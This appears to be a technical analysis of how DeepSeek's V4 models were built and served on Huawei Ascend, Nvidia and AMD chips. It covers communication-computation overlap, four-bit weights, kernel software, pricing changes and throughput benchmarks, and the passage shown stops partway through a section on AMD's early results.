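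An expert layer works in four stages. In "dispatch", each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts. The experts then process it in two rounds of matrix multiplication, which DeepSeek calls Linear-1 and Linear-2. In "combine", the results travel back and the original chip adds them up. If the stages run one after another, the arithmetic units sit idle during dispatch and combine. DeepSeek estimated that perfectly overlapping communication with computation could make a V4-Flash expert layer 1.92 times as fast. Shan and colleagues inferred from this that a layer without overlap spends almost half its time on communication.

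Earlier systems overlapped dispatch with Linear-1, and Linear-2 with combine, but every expert had to finish the first half before any could start the second. DeepSeek instead splits the experts into small groups called waves. A chip holding 48 experts in four waves of twelve, for example, starts computing as soon as the data for the first wave has arrived. While it computes the third wave, it receives data for the fourth and sends back results from the second. DeepSeek put the whole process into a single kernel called MegaMoE.

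This hides all communication only if the communication takes no longer than the computation. DeepSeek's report gives a simple test for that. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token (7,168 in V4-Pro) and d the inner width of an expert (3,072).

An expert multiplies the token's data by three matrices of h × d numbers each. Each matrix takes hd multiplications and hd additions, so the total is 6hd floating-point operations (FLOPs), or about 132 million. Dispatch sends h one-byte numbers and combine returns h two-byte numbers, for a total of 3h bytes, or about 21.5 kilobytes.

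If a chip performs C operations a second and its links carry B bytes a second, the computation takes 6hd/C seconds and the communication takes 3h/B. Communication can hide behind computation when

3h/B ≤ 6hd/C, or equivalently C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOPs per byte.

The length h cancels out, so the limit depends on the width of the experts. A wider expert requires more arithmetic for the same amount of transferred data. V4-Flash's experts are only 2,048 wide, so its limit is stricter, at 4,096.

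### Which chips pass the test

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the Ascend 950's main specifications in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He said the chip would deliver 1 petaFLOP (1,000 trillion operations) a second in FP8, an eight-bit number format, and transfer 2 terabytes a second over its links. The figures for Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X come from SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*.

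| Chip | FP8 computation (TFLOP/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOPs per byte | V4-Pro (limit 6,144) | V4-Flash (limit 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Pass | Pass |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 900 | 5,000 | Pass | Fail |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 576 | about 8,740 | Fail | Fail |

The Ascend 950's ratio is below both limits, by a factor of twelve for V4-Pro. The Nvidia and AMD bandwidths count one direction only. If Huawei's figure counts both, the Ascend's ratio doubles to 1,000, which is still far below either limit.

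The older 910C is also under the limit. Xu gave a figure of 300 petaFLOPs a second for a machine of 384 chips, or about 780 TFLOP/s per chip, and Tom's Hardware lists 784 GB/s for the chip's links, which makes about 1,000 FLOPs per byte. The 910C cannot compute in FP8. If it sent two-byte numbers in both directions, the limit for V4-Pro would fall to 4,608 FLOPs per byte, still well above the chip's ratio.

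A chip that fails the test can still be usable. On the MI355X at full speed, V4-Pro's communication would take about 42% longer than its computation, so the chip would spend some time waiting. Real programs also rarely reach a chip's maximum speed, and slower computation leaves more time for communication to run alongside it. SemiAnalysis thought AMD's narrower links mattered much less than its immature software.

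The B200's result is also somewhat flattering, because its 900 GB/s applies only inside a group of eight chips, or 72 in Nvidia's largest racks. Data going beyond the group uses a slower network. Huawei's supernodes extend fast links to many more chips. The existing machine joins up to 384 of the 910C, and Xu announced one for the end of 2026 with up to 8,192 of the 950DT, the version of the new chip for decode and training.

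Huawei thus has far more bandwidth per unit of computation than V4 needs. Its weakness is computation, where the 950 has less than a quarter of the B200's FP8 speed. DeepSeek's engineers advise chipmakers not to add bandwidth beyond the balance point, because it takes up chip area for little benefit. On these numbers, that advice applies to Huawei more than to any other chipmaker in the table.

DeepSeek measured a speed-up from MegaMoE of 1.50 to 1.73 times in general inference and up to 1.96 times where quick replies matter, such as for AI agents. It did not report separate results for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so the speed-up on Ascend is unknown.

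Huawei's launch-day software also seems to have worked differently from DeepSeek's fused kernel. Shan and colleagues analysed a recording of V4-Flash running on Ascend 950DTs and found separate operators for dispatch and combine. Huawei did overlap other work, such as running the shared expert at the same time as the chosen experts. DeepSeek got its fused kernel working on Ascend, but Huawei's customers may not have received it in April.

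### Four-bit weights

DeepSeek stores V4's experts in MXFP4, a four-bit format. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so each group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. One V4-Pro expert contains about 66 million weights, which take up about 66 megabytes in FP8 and 33 in FP4. At the 950PR's memory speed, reading the expert takes about 41 microseconds in FP8 and 21 in FP4. When a chip serves few users at a time, it spends much of its time reading weights, so using FP4 makes it noticeably faster.

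DeepSeek adapted the model to this rounding during post-training. At each step, the training software rounded the 32-bit weights to FP4, expanded them to FP8 and computed with the result. It then applied the corrections to the 32-bit weights as if no rounding had taken place.

The expansion to FP8 loses no information, because FP8 has two more bits for the size of a number and can absorb the separate scaling factors. This works only if the scaling factors within a block do not differ too much, and DeepSeek checked that V4's weights met this condition. The method let DeepSeek keep its FP8 training software unchanged.

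DeepSeek also used FP4 for the indexer's queries and keys. Separately, it cut the indexer's scores from 32 bits to 16, which made selecting the top k entries twice as fast while keeping 99.7% of the entries selected with 32-bit scores.

Chips differ in which of these formats their circuits can handle directly:

| Chip | FP8 | FP4 | How it can run V4's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H800, H200) | Yes | No | Expand the weights to FP8 |
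| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes | Directly |
| AMD MI355X | Yes | Yes | Directly |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | No | No | Convert the weights to INT8 (eight-bit whole numbers) or BF16 (a 16-bit format) |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Yes | Yes | Directly |

DeepSeek trained V3 in FP8 on Hopper chips in 2024. Huawei's 910C supports only INT8 at that precision, but ChinaTalk mistakenly wrote that Hopper chips "only go to INT8".

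Even on chips with FP4 circuits, V4 gains less speed than the specifications suggest. It multiplies four-bit weights by eight-bit token data, and DeepSeek says that current hardware does this no faster than it multiplies two eight-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at it. For now, FP4 mainly saves memory and the time spent reading from it. Huawei's announced FP4 speed for the 950, 2 petaFLOPs, is therefore a poor guide to V4's speed. The first 950PR card reached only 1.56 petaFLOPs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*.

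Owners of older Ascend machines lose most of the benefit. vLLM's guide to running the smaller model on these machines, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, uses a version converted to 8-bit. The Ascend settings in SGLang's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* likewise turn FP4 experts off and INT8 on.

This is tolerable for V4-Flash, whose weights grow from 160 gigabytes to about 284 and still fit on one server with eight 64-gigabyte chips. V4-Pro's weights would grow from 865 gigabytes to about 1,600. The original weights just fit on one server with eight 128-gigabyte chips, but the converted weights would need two.

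### TileLang and CANN

V4 would normally have run as hundreds of small operations, each with its own kernel and often its own read from and write to memory. DeepSeek fused most of them into larger kernels. On Nvidia chips, the vLLM team made one group of steps 10 to 20 times as fast by fusing them.

DeepSeek wrote most of these kernels in TileLang. Programmers using TileLang describe operations on tiles (rectangular blocks of numbers), and the compiler handles much of the thread and memory management that they would do themselves in CUDA.

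DeepSeek also improved TileLang itself. It moved the routine checks before each kernel starts out of slow Python code, which cut the time they take from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one. It also connected the compiler to Z3, a program that can prove statements about whole numbers. The compiler can use it to check, for example, that a faster way of reading memory is safe.

A TileLang kernel still needs a compiler that supports the chip, and it may run slowly without further tuning. AMD's engineers had TileLang versions of V4's attention kernels for their chips within a week of the release, but by late May they had replaced the main one with a version in Triton, another kernel language.

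On Ascend, TileLang ultimately relies on Huawei's CANN, which has to manage a differently organised chip. According to Shan and colleagues, the Ascend 950 has separate "Cube" cores for multiplying matrices and "Vector" cores for most other arithmetic, such as activation functions and conversions between number formats. Each type runs its own code, so every fused kernel has to be divided between them. A small processor on the chip handles irregular jobs, and a dedicated engine moves data between chips without taking time from the cores.

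In V4's attention, how much work each core gets depends on the length of every conversation the chip is serving, and these lengths change constantly. Huawei's software has the small on-chip processor divide the work once for each new token, and all the layers reuse that division. This avoids a slow round trip to the server's main processor. Huawei also ran the indexer and the merging of tokens alongside other work, and in the CSA layers the merging added no time.

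The 950's new hardware suits sparse attention too. Xu said Huawei had cut the smallest unit of memory access from 512 bytes to 128, which helps with scattered data. A CSA layer reads 1,024 scattered entries for each token. Each entry takes 584 bytes in vLLM's eight-bit layout, according to notes on V4 by yiliu30. To get one entry, a chip would read at least 1,024 bytes with 512-byte units, but could read as few as 640 with 128-byte units. Huawei announced this change seven months before V4's release, so it was not made specifically for V4, though DeepSeek's earlier sparse models may have influenced it.

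Huawei's published examples show that TileLang works on Ascend but is not always preferred. The CANN project has a recipe for running V4-Flash with TileLang, using weights converted to 16 bits. In that recipe, compiling one small operation from V4's hyper-connections, which carry information between layers, cut its running time from 30 microseconds to 7.5, or to 10 if the input size could vary. SGLang's Ascend settings turn off the TileLang version of what appears to be the same operation.

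MegaMoE is much less portable than the TileLang kernels. DeepSeek published it on 16 April, eight days before V4, in its library of matrix kernels. The library's documentation, *DeepGEMM* (Zhao, Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), describes CUDA code for Hopper and Blackwell chips, and MegaMoE is built around NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs. Other chipmakers could copy the method but had to write their own code. AMD's *Mega MoE* does the same job with 16-bit numbers, and *Mega MoE* by the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads uses FP8 weights. DeepSeek did not publish Ascend versions of its own libraries until 30 September.

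V4's weights and the mathematics of its attention carry over to any chip, as does some of its TileLang code, with changes. Engineers have to redo the communication code, the memory layout and the division of work between cores for each make of chip, and Huawei needed early access to do this for Ascend. Even vLLM, which aims to support many kinds of hardware, supports Ascend through a separate plugin.

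### Was V4 designed for Chinese chips?

Digital Life Kha'Zix, a popular Chinese technology blogger, called V4 "from top to bottom, a model designed for domestic chips" in ChinaTalk's translation, citing its use of MXFP4, its TileLang kernels and the success of MegaMoE on Ascend. Shan and colleagues claimed only that DeepSeek had designed V4 "in part" for inference on Ascend. Huawei, which had a stake in the same idea, attributed V4's support on its machines to "chip-model synergy" with DeepSeek, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*.

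DeepSeek's choice of MXFP4 is the best evidence for the claim. Both Blackwell and the new Ascend handle MXFP4 directly, whereas Nvidia's own four-bit format, NVFP4, is not among the formats Xu listed for the Ascend 950. Huawei announced the Ascend's support for MXFP4 in September 2025, early enough to influence V4's post-training. But MXFP4 is an open standard, and OpenAI had already used it for the experts of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, so DeepSeek had good reasons to choose it regardless of Huawei's support.

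TileLang makes a move to Huawei easier, but it also saves DeepSeek's engineers time on Nvidia chips, where they used it to try out new kinds of attention. The kernel tests on Ascend show that DeepSeek wanted V4 to run there, but not that it changed the model to make that possible.

The attention design helps any chip handle long texts. *Serving DeepSeek-V4*, from Together AI, an American company that runs models for customers, explains that the smaller cache lets the company's Blackwell chips handle more requests at once. Nvidia presents V4's mixture of CSA and HCA as the solution to the growing computational demands of long contexts. DeepSeek would have wanted this efficiency even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, because it makes a million-token context window practical.

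MegaMoE is weak evidence for the claim, because it eases bandwidth limits least on Huawei's chips. It is more useful on chips such as Nvidia's and AMD's, which compute very fast relative to the speed of their links. Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens* describes a similar fused kernel for Nvidia's GB300 systems, which Cursor, an American coding-tool company, built because communication had become the bottleneck in its own work.

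A model designed specifically for Ascend would probably look different from V4. It might use HiF8, an eight-bit format that Huawei invented for the 950 and says is nearly as precise as 16 bits. A model designed for the Ascend chips that customers already owned would more likely have INT8 weights, which the 910C can use directly. V4 uses neither format. In its report, DeepSeek also asks hardware makers for changes, such as more power for chips that compute and communicate at the same time, but none of its requests is specific to Huawei.

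The claim is therefore too strong. DeepSeek designed V4 to process long texts efficiently on scarce hardware, and kept it compatible with Huawei's newest chips where the trade-offs were small. Most of the Huawei-specific work was in the surrounding software, which engineers at both companies wrote.

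## V4 in service on Chinese chips

Eight Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, announced support for V4 when DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026. TrendForce listed what each one supported:

| Chipmaker | V4 models | Hardware and software |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Pro and Flash | Ascend A2, A3 and 950 machines |
| Cambricon | Pro and Flash | Chip not named; uses vLLM, with the code on GitHub |
| Moore Threads | Pro and Flash | MTT S5000 card with FlagOS software, in a joint project with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
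| Hygon | Not specified | Its DCU accelerators |
| MetaX, Kunlunxin (Baidu), T-Head (Alibaba), Iluvatar CoreX | Flash | Not specified |

The list is based on the chipmakers' own announcements and includes no speeds. Half of the companies supported only V4-Flash, probably because V4-Pro's 865 gigabytes of weights need a large group of well-connected chips. *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China's AI Chip Landscape*, on besthub.dev, gives a figure of 10 to 20 milliseconds per token for the Ascend 950, or 50 to 100 tokens a second, but does not identify who measured it.

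Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon had all supported V3.2-Exp on its first day in September 2025, so TrendForce went too far in writing that Chinese chips had never before collectively achieved day-zero support. Its claim that such support meant finished tuning and stability testing was also overstated, since DeepSeek was still speeding up its Ascend software in November 2026.

### From running V4 to serving it

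A chip can run V4 once its software loads the model and produces correct text. A commercial service also needs enough chips for all its customers, and software that stays fast when thousands of people use it at once.

The public instructions for Huawei's machines mostly help with the first of these. SGLang recommends settings for running V4-Flash on 8 or 16 cards of the A3 series, which uses Huawei's older 910 chips. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, each user gets a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 a second. That is faster than most people read but slow for a coding agent, which may write thousands of tokens to finish a task.

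The larger model has tighter limits. The settings in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* cap the context at 135,000 tokens, about an eighth of the model's maximum, and limit each group of eight chips to 16 conversations at a time. They also turn off prefix caching, which reuses saved work on text that several requests share, even though DeepSeek's own service depends heavily on it.

DeepSeek was ahead of these guides. SemiAnalysis found that it served part of its official API on Huawei chips from the first day. But adapting the software did not increase the supply of chips, and DeepSeek did not have enough. EqualOcean reported on 24 April that analysts saw V4's support for Ascend as the end of China's reliance on foreign chips, and in the same article relayed DeepSeek's warning about V4-Pro's limited capacity.

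### What V4 cost

At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and V4-Flash cost $0.28, according to *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* (Jungco, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI charged roughly $25 to $30 for comparable models.

V4-Pro was thus about twelve times as expensive as V4-Flash, although it uses only 3.8 times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star, and expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes shipped in volume in the second half of the year.

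DeepSeek changed its prices several times after that:

| Date | V4-Pro, per million output tokens | Flash model, per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | $3.48 | $0.28 |
| Early August | $0.87 | $0.28 |
| From 17 August, Beijing time | $3.96 peak, $1.98 off-peak | $1.32 peak, $0.66 off-peak |
| From 10 September | V4-Pro withdrawn from 14 September | $1.20 peak, $0.60 off-peak (V4.1-Flash) |

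By early August, DeepSeek had cut V4-Pro's price to a quarter of its launch level. It then raised the peak price more than fourfold "to allocate resources more reasonably", as Rai (2026) reports in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. It set the off-peak price at half the peak price to encourage customers to move work to quieter hours. DeepSeek was probably still short of capacity in August, since a company with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to raise prices and shift demand this way.

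The increase was even steeper for "cached" input, text that a model has already processed, which DeepSeek sells at a lower price. 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper, reported in *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026) that V4-Pro's off-peak price for a million cached tokens rose sixfold, from 0.025 to 0.15 yuan. Coding agents reread the same files and instructions at every step, so this price strongly affects what they cost to run. A thousand agent requests, each with 100,000 input tokens (97,200 of them cached) and 1,000 output tokens, cost about 17 yuan before the change and 41 yuan after it, even at off-peak rates.

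### V4.1-Flash

On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash and began to phase out V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and can read images as well as text.

V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, a design DeepSeek calls a "Causal Encoder–Decoder". That is about a sixth of what V4-Pro uses for input and about a third of what it uses for output. The design suits agents, which process far more input than they produce output. DeepSeek also cut the KV cache to a quarter of the previous generation's size in the accelerator's memory and an eighth on disk.

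DeepSeek said V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model also led on several software and cybersecurity benchmarks but trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Yicai.

V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices per million tokens were $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). From 14 September, DeepSeek sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and billed them at V4.1-Flash's prices, until a future V4.1-Pro was ready.

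DeepSeek's forecast of a cheaper V4-Pro did not come true as described. Customers who requested V4-Pro in late September paid about a third of the launch price at peak hours, but they got a different model. DeepSeek attributed the saving to the new design, not to a greater supply of Huawei chips. Customers of the cheaper model paid more than twice April's output price, even at off-peak rates.

### The September and October code releases

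DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its main programming tools on 30 September. It said each one matched a tool it had already released for Nvidia chips, according to 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The release contained:

- TileLang for Ascend, which lets programmers write kernels without using Huawei's lower-level AscendC directly
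- DeepGEMM, for multiplying matrices
- DeepEP, for communication between chips
- FlashMLA, for sparse attention
- TileKernels, for routine arithmetic and memory access
- DeepSelect, for picking items out of large sets of data

DeepSeek said several of these kernels came close to the hardware's maximum speed in important tests. It also thanked Huawei's team for "unreserved" support and disclosed that the two companies were jointly developing a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips. Outside developers could now use DeepSeek's kernels on Ascend, but they still needed a program to combine them into a service.

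DeepSeek published that program, DeepInfer, on 20 October. *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), reports that DeepInfer supports both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It can divide a model among many machines and supports speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. A companion tool, deepseek-recipe, converts text to tokens and back exactly as DeepSeek's official service does, so that other companies' services behave the same way.

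### The December release and its figures

On 1 December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. The release covers kernels, communication, memory management and request scheduling, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies use the code commercially.

DeepSeek also published measurements from two hours of live service on Huawei's 950DT. The 950DT has the same processor core as the 950PR but different memory, according to TrendForce. The model name of the supernode used, "950DT-PC16 UBL128", suggests that it was the 128-chip machine DeepSeek and Huawei had developed together.

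DeepSeek compared the results with those of an unnamed rival. The rival's figures here come from 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal:

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Output speed per conversation | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan (about $17) | 318.1 yuan (about $47) |

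The rival was probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. A business newspaper's analysis, *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026), points out that DeepInfer's hardware requirements list the Blackwell data-centre generation, and that the B200's advantage on DeepSeek's attention kernel is about the same size. But the chips may not have been tested under the same conditions, because DeepSeek took the rival's numbers from public benchmark data, according to 凤凰网科技.

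The short wait for the first token depends on caching. The average request had 98,440 input tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of them, leaving about 2,750 new ones. A user who pasted in a new document of the same length would wait longer.

Caching also explains the most impressive number in the announcement. 凤凰网科技 reports that a fully loaded card handled 929,600 input tokens a second during prefill, but computed only 26,030 of them and read the rest from storage. The larger number is the smaller one divided by 2.8%, the share of tokens that were new, so it mainly measures how repetitive the requests were.

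At September's off-peak prices, such a card would earn about $14 an hour from new input and $10 from cached input. Nearly all the computing is for the new input, so the cached tokens add revenue with very little extra computation. A company whose customers repeat less of their input would earn less per card.

DeepSeek's revenue figure is an estimate based on its list prices and does not deduct the cost of hardware, electricity or staff. On these numbers, an Ascend card is at least as good an investment as a Blackwell chip if it costs no more than about 37% as much to buy and run. The comparison has limited practical use for DeepSeek, which cannot legally buy Blackwell chips in China but can still bring in $17 an hour in revenue from an Ascend card.

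### How the gap changes under load

The Ascend chips come much closer to the rival's speed when they serve few users. In light traffic, the 950DT generated 332 tokens a second for a single user, 94% of the rival's speed, according to *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Its total throughput was only 33% of the rival's for prefill and 42% for decode. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, puts the gap at 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256.

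A demonstration with one user can therefore make the two chips look almost equal. A company that pays for the hardware needs to share it among many customers, and under that load the Ascend chip does about a third as much work as the other chip.

Better software might not close much of this gap. DeepSeek's attention kernel reached 425 trillion operations a second in prefill on the Ascend 950, compared with 1,350 trillion on the B200, according to 赵. In decode it reached 372 trillion on the Ascend and 1,024 trillion on the B200. After an update in late November, the Ascend version used 98.5% of the chip's available computing power in prefill and 86.1% in decode. For both prefill and decode, the Ascend's speed and percentage imply a ceiling of about 432 trillion operations a second.

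Software optimisation cannot bring Chinese chips level with the world's best on this kernel in prefill, where DeepSeek has only 1.5% left to gain. Other parts of the service may have more room for improvement, but most of the difference is in the hardware. Phoenix's analysis of the release was more optimistic, concluding that extreme software optimisation might let Chinese chips catch up.

### How much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascend

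DeepSeek has not disclosed what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips. Its December announcement, as reported by Yicai, mentions only "large-scale user traffic" on Ascend.

That phrase could describe a fairly small number of chips. In November, Yicai reported that DeepSeek Harness, the company's agent product, used 92 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.06 billion a second. If nearly all of these were input tokens, and the cache hit rate matched the one in DeepSeek's measurements, about 1,150 fully loaded 950DTs could process them. Generating the output and handling peak demand would take more chips. But a few thousand Ascend cards could handle a great deal of DeepSeek's traffic, so the announcement is not evidence that Huawei had delivered huge numbers of chips.

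The Ascend service was more than a launch-day demonstration. DeepSeek used it to serve real customers, published its response times and released the code, so anyone with the same machine can test the claims.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of the 950PR

In October, before the production code came out, Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis had tested an Ascend 950PR. Their chip had 128 gibibytes of memory and 28 Cube cores for matrix multiplication. Its monitoring software showed it drawing 203 watts with no program running.

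Several of Shan and Patel's tests used pointer chasing, in which each piece of data contains the address of the next. The chip must finish one read before starting the next, so the time per step measures the delay in reaching memory. They ran more and more copies of a small test at once. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies and 182 with 56, then jumped to 391 with 64. They concluded that the chip had 56 Vector cores and that any further copies had to wait for a second round.

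They then tested each core separately and compared the delays at the same memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, which matched the chip's two pieces of silicon (dies). In a third test, they timed one core while another was busy to see which cores shared resources, and found that each Cube core works with two Vector cores. Programmers can use such information to place related work on cores that are close together.

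Shan and Patel judged Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The memory tests provide little evidence about that judgement because they measure the chip rather than its software. DeepSeek's libraries are better evidence for it, and the December figures have since added support.

"Mature" still seems too generous for most customers. DeepSeek is unusually good at low-level programming and had help from Huawei's engineers, yet it did not publish its production code for Ascend until seven months after V4's release. An engineer who works on AI infrastructure told Phoenix that closely adapting a model and a chip to each other greatly increases the workload. The published code will save other companies some of that work, but a company whose model design differs from DeepSeek's would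 have to redo more of it.

### Yields and supply

Huawei planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by ChinaTalk. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* gives the same number for the whole 950 series and adds that demand might exceed it, because cloud providers and companies that rent out chips also wanted them. By Huawei's and Nvidia's FP8 specifications, 750,000 950PRs equal about 167,000 Nvidia B200s. ChinaTalk estimates that the planned shipments for the year equal about one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality.

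Part of the problem is that many of the chips have flaws. Shan and Patel found 950s with different numbers of cores, memory sizes and cache sizes. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, because some have defects and others use too much power or run too slowly. Huawei sorts both the dies and the memory by quality and sells weaker dies with weaker memory, whereas Nvidia sorts only its processors.

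Sorting lets Huawei sell parts it would otherwise throw away. Many companies do it, and Huawei's older 910B also came in several grades, so sorting alone does not prove that yields are very low. Shan and Patel give no yield percentage. But if many of the 950s shipped fall short of the full specification, a count of them overstates the computing power delivered. Some of the variants may also be test or simulated versions that customers never receive.

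Prices suggest that chips were still scarce in the autumn. A Wallstreetcn headline on 11 September reported that Huawei, Cambricon and others had raised prices for AI chips, in some cases by 20% to 50% within two months. Sellers can rarely raise prices that much when customers have plenty of alternatives, though higher manufacturing costs could also explain the increases.

By December there were some signs that supply was improving. DeepSeek had the 950DT in live service, in line with besthub.dev's roadmap, which dates the chip to the fourth quarter. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei Cloud was starting to offer computing on the 950 outside China. This suggests Huawei could supply at least some customers at home, though it may have set aside a small number of chips to win foreign business.

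Neither sign shows whether Huawei met its target of 750,000. The simplest test of DeepSeek's April forecast would have been to see whether V4-Pro became cheaper and easier to get once the supernodes arrived, but DeepSeek withdrew the model.

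## V4 on Nvidia and AMD chips after the release

As far as anyone has reported, Nvidia and AMD could not start tuning V4 until its public release on 24 April 2026. Their results since then are the best available evidence of how much the lack of early access disadvantaged them. Most of the measurements come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on many kinds of chip.

### Two measures of serving speed

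Throughput per GPU is the number of tokens a chip processes each second for all its users. It largely determines what each token costs. Speed per user, which SemiAnalysis calls interactivity, is the number of tokens each user receives per second.

Raising a GPU's total output usually lowers the speed each user gets. To generate a token, the GPU has to read the weights it needs from memory. With one user, each round of reading produces a single token. With 64 users, the GPU can apply the same weights to many conversations before it reads the next ones, so it produces far more text in total. But each round takes longer because it requires more arithmetic, involves more of the model's experts and reads 64 KV caches, so every user waits longer for the next token.

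On 21 May, SemiAnalysis ran V4-Pro on a server with eight MI355Xs, AMD's competitor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With one request at a time, the user got 57 tokens a second and each GPU processed 59. With 256 requests at once, each GPU processed 2,256 tokens a second, but each user got 9.4. With 512 requests, both numbers fell.

These throughput figures seem to count the prompt as well as the answer. Each test request has a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,024, so the total is nine times the answer. On 25 April, eight users on eight GPUs each received 2.43 tokens a second. Nine times 2.43 is 21.9, close to the measured throughput of 20.4 per GPU, and the time spent reading prompts can explain the difference. By the same reasoning, about 250 of the 2,256 tokens in the May result were generated text.

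Users also care how long they wait for the first token. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that services for AI agents typically deliver the first token within 0.2 to 5 seconds for nine out of ten requests. A serving program can raise its throughput by holding new requests until it has a fuller batch, so a high throughput figure can come with a long wait.

### Nvidia's first weeks

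In its launch post, Nvidia said V4-Pro ran at more than 150 tokens a second per user on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. It also said the rack did 30 times as much work per watt as the older H200 at a similar speed per user. It credited both results to InferenceX tests. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support* highlighted another launch figure of almost 3,500 tokens a second per GPU, which came from a different Blackwell machine, almost certainly running at a much lower speed per user.

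Shan and colleagues recorded when each of the main features started working with V4-Pro:

| Feature | Nvidia | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Original FP4 weights | Release day | About a week later |
| V4's built-in speculative decoding | Day 3 | By week 4 |
| Prefill and decode on separate machines | Release day, on the GB200 | Not working on 9 June |

Nvidia's chips were far ahead on all three thanks to vLLM and SGLang, even though Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM was broken for more than a week.

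V4 still had room to get much faster on Nvidia's chips. The B300, a newer version of Blackwell, became three times as fast with SGLang in less than a week, largely because of DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel. The B200 improved more slowly. With vLLM at 50 tokens a second per user, its throughput rose from about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt of data-centre power on release day to nearly 500,000 on 5 June. The power per GPU did not change, so Shan and colleagues attribute the entire increase, about 1.7 times, to software.

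Nvidia claimed a bigger improvement for its largest systems, saying in a June post that software had cut the cost of V4's tokens on Blackwell by up to a factor of five in about a month. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs* puts the cost on a GB300 NVL72 at about $0.30 per million tokens before and $0.06 after. Such estimates divide the hourly cost of the hardware by the number of tokens it processes in an hour, so if the hourly cost stays the same, a fivefold fall in cost per token means a fivefold rise in throughput.

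Nvidia chose the figures, but its charts used InferenceX data, and SemiAnalysis also saw large gains on this machine. Shan and colleagues credit software changes on the same chips, namely a four-bit version of MegaMoE and a new division of work within the rack. Engineers spread the experts used in decode over 16 GPUs instead of 8 and assigned more GPUs to processing prompts.

The $0.06 figure is still hard to interpret without the speed per user. In early June, Shan and colleagues reported a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens on the GB300, at 50 tokens a second per user. Nvidia may have calculated its lower figure at a slower speed, or counted prompt tokens as well as output tokens.

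### AMD's 110-fold improvement

V4 ran much worse on AMD's chips on the first day. The MI355X could not yet run V4-Pro's original weights, so SemiAnalysis had to use an FP8 version. AMD's software also lacked kernels for much of the model and used slow general-purpose routines instead. No user got more than 2.4 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. ATOM, AMD's own serving program, was somewhat faster but could serve only one user at a time because it had room for only one conversation's KV cache.

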